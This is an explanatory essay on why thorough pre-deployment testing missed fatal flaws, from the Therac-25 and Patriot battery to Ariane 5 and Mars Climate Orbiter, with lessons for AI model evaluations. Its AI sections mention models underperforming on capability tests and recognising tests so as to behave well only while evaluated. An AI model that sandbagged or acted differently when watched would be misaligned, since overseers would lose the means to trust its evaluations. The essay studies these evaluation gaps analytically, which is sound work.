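# Why thorough pre-deployment testing missed fatal flaws, and what AI evaluations should learn

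## What a passed test is supposed to show

Pre-deployment testing is the search for a product's faults before anyone depends on it. Engineers put spacecraft, aircraft, medical machines and large programs through a test campaign, the planned series of tests a system must pass before launch or release. Companies that build large AI models have a newer version of this practice. They run tests called evaluations on each new model and commonly publish the results in a document called a system card. In both fields, a pass serves as evidence of how the product will behave in use, which nobody has seen yet.

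Spacecraft are the clearest engineering example because they can rarely be repaired after launch. *Flight Systems Integration & Test* (Wright, 2018), a guide from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, therefore describes the test phase as the last defence against a fault.

### A spacecraft test campaign

NASA's systems engineering handbook distinguishes verification from validation. Verification establishes that a product meets its written requirements, while validation establishes that it does what the customer wanted, in the place where the customer will use it. A product can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements left something out.

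The campaign starts with single components. To qualify the design of a radio or a valve, engineers expose it to conditions worse than they expect in flight, such as more heat or harder shaking, to learn how much margin it has. They do this once per design, and NASA's outline for a test plan allows them to use a unit that will never fly. Every unit that will fly then goes through a shorter acceptance test for mistakes in workmanship. So the evidence that a particular valve will survive launch comes partly from a different valve, and it applies only if the two are alike. Engineers start with components because, as NASA advises, a fault costs a project least when it is found early and at the lowest level of assembly.

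In the next stage, integration, technicians join components into subassemblies, subassemblies into subsystems, subsystems into a spacecraft, and finally the spacecraft to its launch vehicle, with a functional test at each step. Before they connect two boxes, they check the wiring and voltages at the connectors. Wright recommends testing subsystems one at a time, because a team that adds two at once and then sees something odd will struggle to tell which caused it.

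Once the spacecraft is assembled, system testing begins. The team runs it in its various flight modes and then exposes it to the conditions it will meet. Wright prefers to test for electromagnetic interference first, then vibration and noise, then heat and cold. If a late test forces a design change, the team may have to repeat the earlier ones, and an electromagnetic test is much easier to repeat than weeks in a thermal vacuum chamber. Engineers in the field say "Test as you fly, and fly as you test," and NASA also wants an end-to-end test where practicable. This test runs the whole chain, from first input to final effect, on the flight hardware in its flight configuration.

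Some parts cannot work on the ground. Antennas and solar panels that unfold in weightlessness usually need a rig to carry their weight on Earth, and for some checks the team only releases the mechanism and catches it after the first movement. Explosive devices that release or open something in flight work only once, so engineers cannot fire the one that will fly and instead test the circuit leading to it. They test software and command sequences on a "flatsat", a set of spare or engineering-model electronics wired together on laboratory benches to stand in for the spacecraft. Where no hardware exists yet, they use calculation and computer simulation.

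All of these substitutes are reasonable, but each replaces the real part with somebody's understanding of it. A simulation good enough for one purpose may be useless for another. The US Department of Defense has a formal step for this called accreditation, which its *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) defines as the official certification that a simulation's results are acceptable for their intended use.

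### Developmental and operational testing

Military testers also distinguish between developmental and operational testing, a distinction that matters for AI. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications, while operational testing checks whether ordinary users can do their job with it in realistic conditions. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report from the US government's audit office (GAO), both contractors and the government conduct developmental tests before initial production or deployment. Only the government conducts operational tests, which take place before full-rate production and have traditionally used units from the first small production run. The DoD definition of operational testing specifies a production-representative system, realistic combat conditions and "typical military users".

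A radio could meet its range specification on the bench and still fail operationally because a tired soldier in gloves cannot retune it. In the traditional Air Force sequence, that radio would go back to developmental testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, says this loop has worked well for most weapon systems for seventy years, but the committee thought it fails for AI. An AI model in the field is certain to meet conditions absent from its training data, and its developers keep retraining it, so testing has no single end point.

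### What an AI developer releases

The core of a modern AI product is a file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on large amounts of data adjusts billions or trillions of weights until the model produces useful output. Nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand, and researchers often cannot trace why a given input leads to a given output, whereas spacecraft engineers have drawings to work from.

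A model's weights need serving hardware, meaning specialised chips and supporting software, to run. They usually come with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's words. A scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory, turns it into an agent that can browse the web or edit files. Developers often add filters that block harmful requests or answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

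Changing any of these parts can change what users get while the weights stay fixed. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported shortcomings in some areas of child safety. It said it had largely dealt with them by editing the system prompt of its chat product, and it left retraining for future models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later release, describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as the same model "under the hood", with filters added to Fable. A test result for one is informative about the other, but releasing one to the public is different from releasing the other because of those filters.

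### Two kinds of evaluation

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of safety evaluation that developers run before launch. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as helping with a cyberattack. An alignment evaluation tests how the model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives people when it could.

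The game "Make-me-say", from Google DeepMind, is a harmless example of a capability test. The model has to get a human conversation partner, who does not know about the game, to say a particular word. A model that often wins has some skill at steering people.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design safer proxies for the harmful tasks, try to get the model to do them, and restrict the model if it succeeds. If it fails, they infer that it lacks the dangerous ability. That inference is valid only if any model that can do the harmful task can also do the proxy. A model that loses at "Make-me-say" might still be able to manipulate people in ways the word game doesn't test. It might also have played below its ability because the testers' elicitation, their effort to bring out its best performance,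 fell short.

The simplest example of an alignment test is asking an AI agent whether it objects to being shut down. Shevlane and colleagues regard a "no" as very weak evidence, since it doesn't indicate what the agent would do with a real or convincing opportunity to avoid shutdown. They recommend testing across a wide range of settings, including ones designed to tempt the model. Even then, an alignment test can't be as conclusive as a successful capability test, because one success proves that a model can do something, while no number of good answers proves that it would never act otherwise.

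Developers now report capability and alignment results together. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives alignment scores from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. It also gives a capability result for running an online influence campaign. That result comes from a "helpful-only" version of the model, not the fully trained version, which refused the task.

### Six assumptions

Concluding that a system is safe to use because it passed a test requires further assumptions that are not themselves test results. Barnett and Thiergart name three such assumptions for existing models: evaluators have considered every relevant threat, the proxy tasks are valid, and elicitation was adequate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks for enough trials, test inputs that resemble real ones, and results that hold beyond the particular prompts used. *When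 Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which works from examples in automated driving, proposes an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what has to be true for a measurement to support a claim.

Six assumptions are enough to cover tests of both thrusters and chatbots. Each failure below, from 1985 to 2026, violated at least one of them.

1. What the testers tested is what people will use. For a spacecraft this means the same hardware, software and settings. AI developers depart from it on purpose at times: Anthropic describes it as standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that ship with released models. That makes sense for measuring raw ability, but the result then describes a configuration the public never gets. The product can also change after the tests. OpenAI (2026) released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and added an appendix to the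 system card on September 29 to cover Dots, always-on agents that run on the same model. Evidence about the model extends to the agents only as far as the new software around it makes no difference, or somebody tests it again.

2. The test conditions match the conditions of use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same as their colder counterparts on standard tests. The tests simply did not contain the kind of conversation in which the fault appeared.

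3. The measurement is correct. NASA's handbook makes the lead engineer responsible for checking that the instruments were in calibration, because a faulty instrument can pass a faulty product. In AI the instrument is often a question set plus a scoring rule. Bengio and colleagues point out that models can reach the right answer in multiple-choice tests by shortcuts, which inflates the score without anyone having cheated.

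4. The tests covered enough combinations, trials and running time. A system with 30 on-off settings has more than a billion combinations, and a fault that needs a month of continuous running will not turn up in a week. For repeated trials, Kaur shows how to calculate what a clean result is worth. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, and testers want to know which. At the worse rate it would still get through 520 prompts without one harmful answer about 59 percent of the time (0.999 multiplied by itself 520 times). At the better rate it would do so about 77 percent of the time. The ratio of the two is 0.77, so somebody who began at even odds should still think the worse rate about 44 percent likely after a perfect score. For commoner harms the same test is quite strong: between one in 100 and one in 200, a clean sheet shifts the odds about fourteenfold.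 But once the worse rate falls below roughly one in 72,000, a clean run of even 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds that it is the true one.

5. The thing behaves the same when nobody is testing it. Engineers rarely have to write this one down, since a valve cannot tell a test bench from orbit. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that an AI model might, and might behave well for as long as the evaluation lasted. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This also damages the arithmetic of the fourth assumption, which treats each prompt as a roughly independent trial. If a model recognises the test and settles on one policy for all of it, Kaur argues, thousands of answers may carry little more information than that single policy does.

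6. Somebody acts on a bad result. NASA's rule is that when a test produces anything other than the expected outcome, testing should stop while the team works out whether the fault lies in the product or in the test. For an AI model the response can be to withhold it, as Anthropic did in April 2026, when a large jump in the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview led the company to keep it from general release and offer it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It can also be to release the model with more protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against harmful cyber actions accordingly. Both companies acted on what they found. The second course makes safety depend on the safeguards, though, and those then need a test campaign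 of their own.

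## 1985 to 1991: timing faults, clock drift and a faulty measuring instrument

In these years, a radiation machine failed after an unusual order of keystrokes, and a missile battery failed after an unusually long run. Their makers had not planned for either condition. The Hubble Space Telescope failed because the instrument used to check its mirror was faulty.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating tumours, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the US and Canada had eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

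The machine worked in two modes. In electron mode it fired a beam of electrons at the patient, and magnets mounted on a rotating turntable spread the beam to a safe strength. In X-ray mode the turntable moved a target and a filter into the beam's path. The filter absorbs so much that the beam has to be about 100 times stronger than in electron mode, so it is extremely dangerous if the turntable is in the wrong position. The older Therac-20 guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that block the beam unless the parts are in place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for these checks.

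AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they pressed him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL had done a little testing on a simulator and the rest mostly on the complete machine. It excluded leftover programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, with no justification for the figure.

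In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the prescription called for electrons. This was a common slip, because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e", pressed return through the other fields and saw the message that the beam was ready. As Leveson and Turner explain it, the software had meanwhile done the following:

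1. One part of the program read the original "x", looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began setting a series of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. The program was supposed to notice any edit during those eight seconds. It paused after each magnet, and during a pause it looked for edits only if a certain marker in memory was on. The pause routine switched that marker off the first time it ran, so the program ignored edits during every later pause.
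3. Another part of the program, running at the same time, controlled the turntable. It read the corrected "e" and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The operator finished her correction and returned the cursor to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up. The first part of the program therefore never detected the change, and kept the X-ray settings. No check compared those settings with the position of the turntable.

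Programmers call this a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous activities finishes first. The patient should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. He died five months after the treatment. The account of the code comes from AECL, and Leveson and Turner warn that it leaves some questions unanswered.

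Two AECL engineers spent the next day testing the machine and could not reproduce the error. An outside firm looked for an electrical fault and found none, so the centre put the machine back into service. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could make the error message appear. The trigger was typing speed. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce the fault at will, and an AECL engineer who tried it the next day failed until Hager told him to type faster.

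This is probably why testing had not revealed the fault. A tester without the operator's practice would take longer than eight seconds to make the correction. AECL had no single test plan for the software, so there is no record of how its testers typed. But its engineers failed to find the fault even when they looked for it. Before AECL installed the first machine, operators complained that entering a treatment took too long, so the company let them copy existing values by pressing return, which also made fast editing easier.

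Students could trigger the fault as well as practised typists. The University of Chicago taught students on a Therac-20, which ran related software. Whenever a new class began, the machine blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, and then ran normally for months. After the Tyler accidents, the university's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the blown fuses to the same bug, which the students set off with what he called "creative methods of editing". The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, and for years the blown fuses were the only sign of the bug. Beginners and experts both did things that a tester following a procedure would not.

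A different fault caused an overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The turntable had a third position, in which a lamp and a mirror showed the operator where the beam would land, and the beam was never supposed to fire there. Leveson and Turner describe a routine that ran several hundred times while the operator set up a treatment, adding one to a counter on every pass. The program checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter occupied one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command just as the counter rolled over, and the machine fired at full energy with the turntable still in the lamp position. The patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

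Repeated testing can find a fault like this, but only with many attempts. If the command falls at random among the passes, about one attempt in 256 will hit the gap. A tester who tried it 100 times, with the turntable in the dangerous position each time, would have about a 68 percent chance of missing the fault, and would need about 770 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. AECL's tests after the accident indicated that the machine was working perfectly. The company found the flaw when it examined the software, and repaired it by giving the counter a fixed non-zero value on each pass.

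AECL had already misread an earlier warning, an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. It could not reproduce the malfunction but suspected a faulty switch, so it redesigned the switch mechanism and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at Yakima developed unexplained burns that winter, the hospital's staff ruled out the machine partly because of this figure. Leveson and Turner think that software probably caused the Hamilton overdose too.

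Leveson and Turner also caution against making too much of the individual bugs, since almost any complex program will misbehave under some conditions. In their view, the worse mistake was to build a machine that relied on software alone to protect the patient from errors. The eventual repairs support this view, because AECL added a circuit that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse and a separate sensor for the turntable. They also say that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as a situation that nobody told the programmers to handle, rather than from coding errors. Hardware protection did not become standard afterwards. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, noted that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them.

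### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot missile battery assigned to defend the area never engaged the Scud. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery's computer was searching the wrong part of the sky, and the error had been growing since the system was switched on.

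After a Patriot radar detected an object, the computer predicted where it would be next and processed signals only from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the target's velocity and on time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a recurring fraction (0.000110011001100...), just as a third is in decimal. The computer's registers, the small stores in which it did arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so they could store only part of the fraction. *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* (Arnold, 1996) shows that the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095, so the computed time fell behind by that fraction of a second with each tick of the clock.

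There are 3,600,000 tenths of a second in 100 hours, and 3,600,000 times 0.000000095 is about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated the drift for several running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by about half its width, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They also expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours, to avoid detection, and in four hours the range gate shifts by less than 30 metres. In the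 Gulf, the Army put the batteries in fixed positions, left them on, and used them against missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

The lost precision explains only part of the failure. To track a missile, a computer needs the time between two radar pulses. If both clock readings are slow by nearly the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. Skeel (1992) reports in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that when the Army adapted the software for fast ballistic missiles, its programmers added a more accurate way of converting clock time but did not put it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was then subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the whole accumulated error appeared in the result.

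If Skeel is right, an improvement to the software made a harmless inaccuracy dangerous, and the original version might well have passed a 100-hour test. To catch the fault, the Army would have had to run a long test again after the change, and it modified the software six times during the conflict.

The Army received a warning on February 11, when Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift of the range gate after eight hours reached the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software. Israeli crews had recorded the data from their own Patriots. US commanders declined to record data from theirs because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the Army could easily have calculated the 20-hour limit from the Israeli data. GAO found that Army officials never did that calculation, because they assumed that other users were not running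 their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

They corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds, but a crew that did not know the limit could not tell when to restart. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. By September the Army had run an endurance test to look for other problems with long running times.

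The clock error explains why this battery did not fire at the Scud, but a correct clock might not have saved the 28 soldiers. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### The Hubble mirror

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and found within two months that it could not focus it properly. The telescope was supposed to gather 70 percent of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, but the actual radius was 0.7 arcseconds. In *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (NASA, 1990), a board led by Lew Allen, the director of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, traced the fault to the main mirror, which was too flat away from its centre, with an error ten times the tolerance.

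Opticians make a telescope mirror by repeatedly reflecting light off the glass to measure its shape, then polishing away a little wherever it is too high. The test is easy for a spherical mirror, but Hubble's mirror had to be a slightly different shape, a hyperboloid. For such mirrors opticians use a null corrector, a set of lenses or mirrors that changes the test light so that a mirror of exactly the right shape looks spherical. The corrector is in effect a template for the mirror. The reflected light forms a pattern of bright and dark lines called fringes, and the optician polishes until the fringes show no error.

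Perkin-Elmer, the company that made the mirror, designed a new null corrector with two small mirrors and a lens. Its accuracy depended on the spacing of these parts, which had to be correct to within 0.01 millimetres. When Allen's board measured the device in 1990, still in place at the factory, the lens was about 1.3 millimetres too far from the lower mirror, or 130 times the permitted error.

The records were missing, so the board had to reconstruct the likely cause. Technicians had set the distance with a metal rod, bouncing a focused beam of light off its end. A cap over the end had a small hole to keep the beam centred and a coating to stop the cap from reflecting. Some of the coating had broken away beside the hole, and the beam apparently reflected off the bare patch, 1.3 millimetres from the end of the rod. When the board tried this with the original equipment, it found the mistake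 easy to make, "even probable". There was also a visible sign of trouble when the adjusting screws could not move the lens as far as the measurement seemed to require, and the technicians put in spacers to make up the difference.

Perkin-Elmer then polished the mirror until it matched the template to within 0.014 of a wavelength of the test light, which was better than the contract required. Because the template was wrong, this gave the mirror a precise but incorrect shape. Further tests with the same null corrector could only confirm the match. The company had planned to be able to recheck the spacing at any time, but the rod for the larger Hubble mirror was too long to fit into the assembled device, and nobody measured the spacing again.

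Two other instruments showed the error. The first was an inverse null corrector, a device that imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror and helped technicians align the apparatus. It should have produced clean fringes when placed under the main null corrector, but it showed spherical aberration, the distortion in which light from different parts of a mirror comes to a focus at different distances. Perkin-Elmer's staff blamed the spacing of the inverse corrector's own lenses. The second instrument was an older type of null corrector made only of lenses. The staff used it on the finished mirror to measure the curvature at the centre, which the main device could not measure because of the holes in its own mirrors. It also showed spherical aberration, but they dismissed the result because they considered the instrument less precise.

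It was less precise, as they said, but that was a bad reason to ignore it. The company wanted accuracy of about 0.01 of a wavelength and believed only its new device could provide it, but the mirror's error was about 0.4 of a wavelength. The board later found the lens-only corrector accurate to 0.02 and the inverse corrector to 0.14, so either could have detected a fault that large. Both also showed the same kind of distortion, which would have been unlikely if their errors had separate causes. Staff called the main null corrector "certified" and the others "uncertified", but the board could find no document certifying the main one.

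These results deeply worried some people in the division that made the mirror. They told their managers, but the matter went no further. According to NASA, the division worked behind closed doors on a project that had risen several-fold in cost and was in danger of cancellation. After the polishing was finished, the company abandoned the final data review and reassigned the team to save money.

An end-to-end test of the whole telescope at full accuracy would have cost about as much as the optical assembly itself, because it needed additional mirrors at least as large as Hubble's own. The board accepted that this would have been very hard to justify. It thought a much cruder test could have caught so large an error, and an advisory group had suggested simple checks of that sort before launch. NASA also had a backup mirror from Eastman Kodak, made with two null correctors of different designs,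 but nobody used it or Kodak's instruments as a cross-check. The board admitted that it was judging with hindsight and that managers at the time had many other problems to deal with, but the advisory group's suggestion had not depended on hindsight.

### Time, order and instruments

Running time and the order of events are test conditions, like heat and vibration. More hours of testing help expose a fault like the Yakima counter, which has the same small chance of appearing at each attempt. They won't expose a clock error if every session begins with a restart, because a thousand eight-hour runs never reach the twentieth hour. They are also unlikely to expose a race condition if all the testers type at the same moderate speed. Engineers have to find out how long people will leave a system running and how they will handle it, and then test beyond that. Clock errors still caused failures long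 after the Patriot, including in 2019, when a wrong mission timer spoiled the first orbital flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule.

The Hubble mirror shows how a precise test can miss a serious error. If the same instrument guides the making of a product and inspects the result, any fault in the instrument is built into the product, and the inspection can't detect it. Repeating the test only makes people more confident. A second instrument of a different design can reveal the fault, and it can be much less precise than the first, provided it can detect an error that would ruin the product. Perkin-Elmer had two such instruments, but no rule for what to do when their results conflicted with those of the instrument it trusted.

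## 1996 to 1999: three spacecraft lost to gaps between test and flight

Between June 1996 and December 1999, Europe lost a new rocket on its first flight and NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars. All three projects had long test campaigns, but the testers had examined some parts only separately, or in conditions unlike those of the flight. None of the faults needed unusual keystrokes or a hundred hours of running to appear.

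### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket took off from Kourou in French Guiana, flew normally for about half a minute, then swerved off course, broke up and exploded. The independent Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found the cause within seven weeks. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to a piece of software that had worked well on an older rocket, Ariane 4, and that Ariane 5 did not need.

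A rocket's main computer steers using measurements of which way the rocket is pointing and how fast it is moving. On Ariane 5 these measurements came from an inertial reference system, a box of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The rocket carried two of them with identical hardware and software, one in use and the other running as a backup. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

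Before launch, each unit has to be aligned by finding the directions of gravity and north. This takes 45 minutes or more, and the calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still. On earlier Ariane rockets, though, the alignment program kept running for 50 seconds after the unit went into flight mode shortly before lift-off. This let controllers stop the countdown at the last moment, restart it without a new alignment, and still catch a short launch window. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that people thought it unwise to change a program that worked.

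On the first flight, the leftover program caused the following sequence:

1. The alignment program kept running after lift-off and treated the rocket's movement as an error in the sensors. One of the values it calculated, called the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity.
2. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias became too large for the program to convert from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767.
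3. The failed conversion produced an error. The specification required the unit to respond to any such error by reporting it, saving a record of it and shutting down its processor. The backup unit shut down first, almost 37 seconds after the start of the engine ignition sequence. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
4. As it failed, the active unit sent out diagnostic data. The main computer processed this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
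5. The rocket turned so sharply that the airflow tore it apart, 39 seconds after the start of the sequence.

The alignment program would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after the units failed.

The programmers had looked for every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload within a target of 80 percent of capacity. They left the horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was correct for Ariane 4, whose trajectory kept the horizontal bias below the limit while the alignment program was running. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification,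 so a supplier testing the unit against that specification had no reason to test it under Ariane 5 flight conditions.

The backup unit guarded only against random breakdowns, so it could not help. If each unit had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a launch, and the breakdowns were independent, both would fail on about one launch in a million. But the second unit gives no protection against a design error, because it runs the same program on the same movements. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the whole Ariane programme had concentrated on random hardware failures, and that the supplier was only following the instructions it had been given when it made the processor stop. Both units were still in working order when they shut down. If they had kept sending their best estimates, the error might have done little harm.

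The project had two good opportunities to find the fault on the ground. One was the qualification of the inertial unit. The supplier tested it rigorously for environmental conditions, even beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody ran it through a simulated Ariane 5 countdown and flight. Engineers could have put the unit on a turntable to simulate the rocket's rotation and fed artificial accelerometer signals into its electronics, since no test bench can reproduce a rocket's acceleration in all three directions. The board concluded that this test was feasible and would have exposed the fault.

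The other opportunity was a large series of closed-loop simulations of complete flights. In a closed-loop test, the system's outputs affect its later inputs. When the main computer moves a nozzle, for example, the simulated rocket turns and the computer receives new readings. The engineers simulated the normal trajectory, disturbed trajectories and equipment failures, with much of the real equipment connected. But they replaced the two inertial units with software models that imitated their output. These models did not contain the alignment program, so they could not fail as the real units did. The engineers used the real unit only in simpler tests of its electrical connections and communications.

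The project originally planned to connect the real units and feed them artificial signals, but it reversed this decision in 1992, mainly because the units counted as already qualified and the artificial signals would not be accurate enough to test the precision of the guidance. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought the project had drawn the wrong conclusion. Engineers could calculate the precision. They needed the system test to show that the equipment worked together on this particular rocket, so it was better to accept less accurate signals. A fairly crude test could have revealed a very large fault, as with the Hubble mirror.

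The project's rule was to check at each level of testing whatever the previous level could not. But the unit was tested without the trajectory, then left out of the simulations that included the trajectory. Reviewers had dealt with thousands of other problems on Ariane 5 but missed this gap. The board advised using a simulator in place of real equipment only after carefully checking that earlier tests had covered everything the equipment would have to do.

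The evidence for this explanation is unusually good. Searchers recovered both inertial units near the launch site, and investigators read the record of the error from the units' memory. When engineers later ran the unit's software with the actual flight trajectory, it failed in the same way.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study Martian weather and relay signals from a lander that would arrive ten weeks later. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) handled navigation. On September 23, 1999, the orbiter fired its main engine to enter orbit, passed behind Mars and never regained contact. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) attributes the loss to a wrong unit of measurement in a program on the ground.

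The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, flywheels that turn the spacecraft one way by spinning the other way. Sunlight pushed slightly on the orbiter, and the wheels spun faster and faster to resist that push. The orbiter therefore had to fire small thrusters from time to time while the wheels slowed down. Each firing also changed its path a little, and the navigators had to include that change in their calculations.

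A program at Lockheed Martin calculated the impulse of each thruster firing, meaning its force multiplied by its duration, and wrote it to a file for JPL. The file's specification required newton-seconds, but the program used pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so JPL's software underestimated the impulse of every firing by a factor of 4.45.

Suppose a firing had an impulse of one pound-second, or 4.45 newton-seconds. The orbiter weighed 629 kilograms at launch, so its velocity would change by about 7 millimetres per second. JPL's software would read the same figure as one newton-second and calculate a change of 1.6 millimetres per second. Over 100 days, that 5.5-millimetre-per-second error would put the spacecraft about 47 kilometres from its predicted position, ignoring gravity and any later corrections.

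The unit error mattered so much because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The navigators thought of the orbiter as similar to an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, which had solar panels on both sides. The orbiter had a panel on only one side, so sunlight turned it much more strongly. The engineers had planned to flip it over every day to cancel this effect, but they later decided that this "barbecue" mode was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators. The extra firings would have been much less of a problem with the right units. The spacecraft might also have survived the wrong units if the thrusters had fired only as often as expected. The final altitude error was about 170 kilometres, and if the error grew in proportion to the number of firings, the expected number would have caused an error of only 12 to 17 kilometres.

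The planned altitude of the first closest approach was 226 kilometres, and NASA considered 80 kilometres the lowest the orbiter could survive. The estimates fell as it neared Mars:

| Time of estimate | Altitude of first closest approach (km) |
|---|---|
| Last course correction, September 15 | 226 (planned) |
| The following week | 150 to 170 |
| About an hour before the engine burn | as low as 110 |
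| After the loss, using the correct units | 57 |

The navigators had seen signs of trouble for months. At first they could not use the thruster files because of errors in the format and in the data on the spacecraft's orientation, which took four months to fix. Within a week of receiving usable files in April 1999, they could see that the figures underestimated the effect of the firings, but it was hard to tell by how much. They measured the orbiter's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only movement towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways to that line.

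The navigators also calculated the orbiter's path in three ways, using Doppler measurements, distance measurements, and both together. Doppler measurements alone consistently put the path closer to Mars. According to NASA, the team never resolved the disagreement. Its members discussed their concerns informally and by email instead of entering them in the project's problem-tracking system, which would have required a formal answer. The team was very small and was running three missions at once. Just before arrival, people discussed an extra course correction to raise the orbiter's path, but nobody had prepared the procedures for one, and there was no time left to do so.

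After the loss, the navigators took the discrepancies to the spacecraft engineers on September 27, and the unit error was found two days later. Throughout the flight, the orbiter's own software had used the correct units and regularly sent its calculated velocity changes to Earth, but the navigators did not know about these data until long after launch. NASA thought that comparing the orbiter's data with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the mistake.

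A ground test could have found the error before launch. The team that wrote the thruster software did not use the file specification properly when writing or testing the program. NASA's investigators found no sign of an end-to-end test of this software and could not establish whether anyone had checked it independently. The navigators joined the project shortly before launch and took no part in testing the ground software they would depend on. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for its staff, quotes Tom Gavin of JPL, who blamed "the failure of us to look at it end-to-end and find it" more than the original error. Units are easy to confuse even in hindsight, and the case study itself states that the mistake increased the figures by a factor of 4.45, when it made them too small.

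For the test to catch the error, engineers would have had to calculate separately, in advance, how a firing of known strength would change the spacecraft's path, then compare that with the navigation software's result. The file would have passed a check that only confirmed JPL's software could open it and read the numbers, since a number in pound-seconds looks like any other number.

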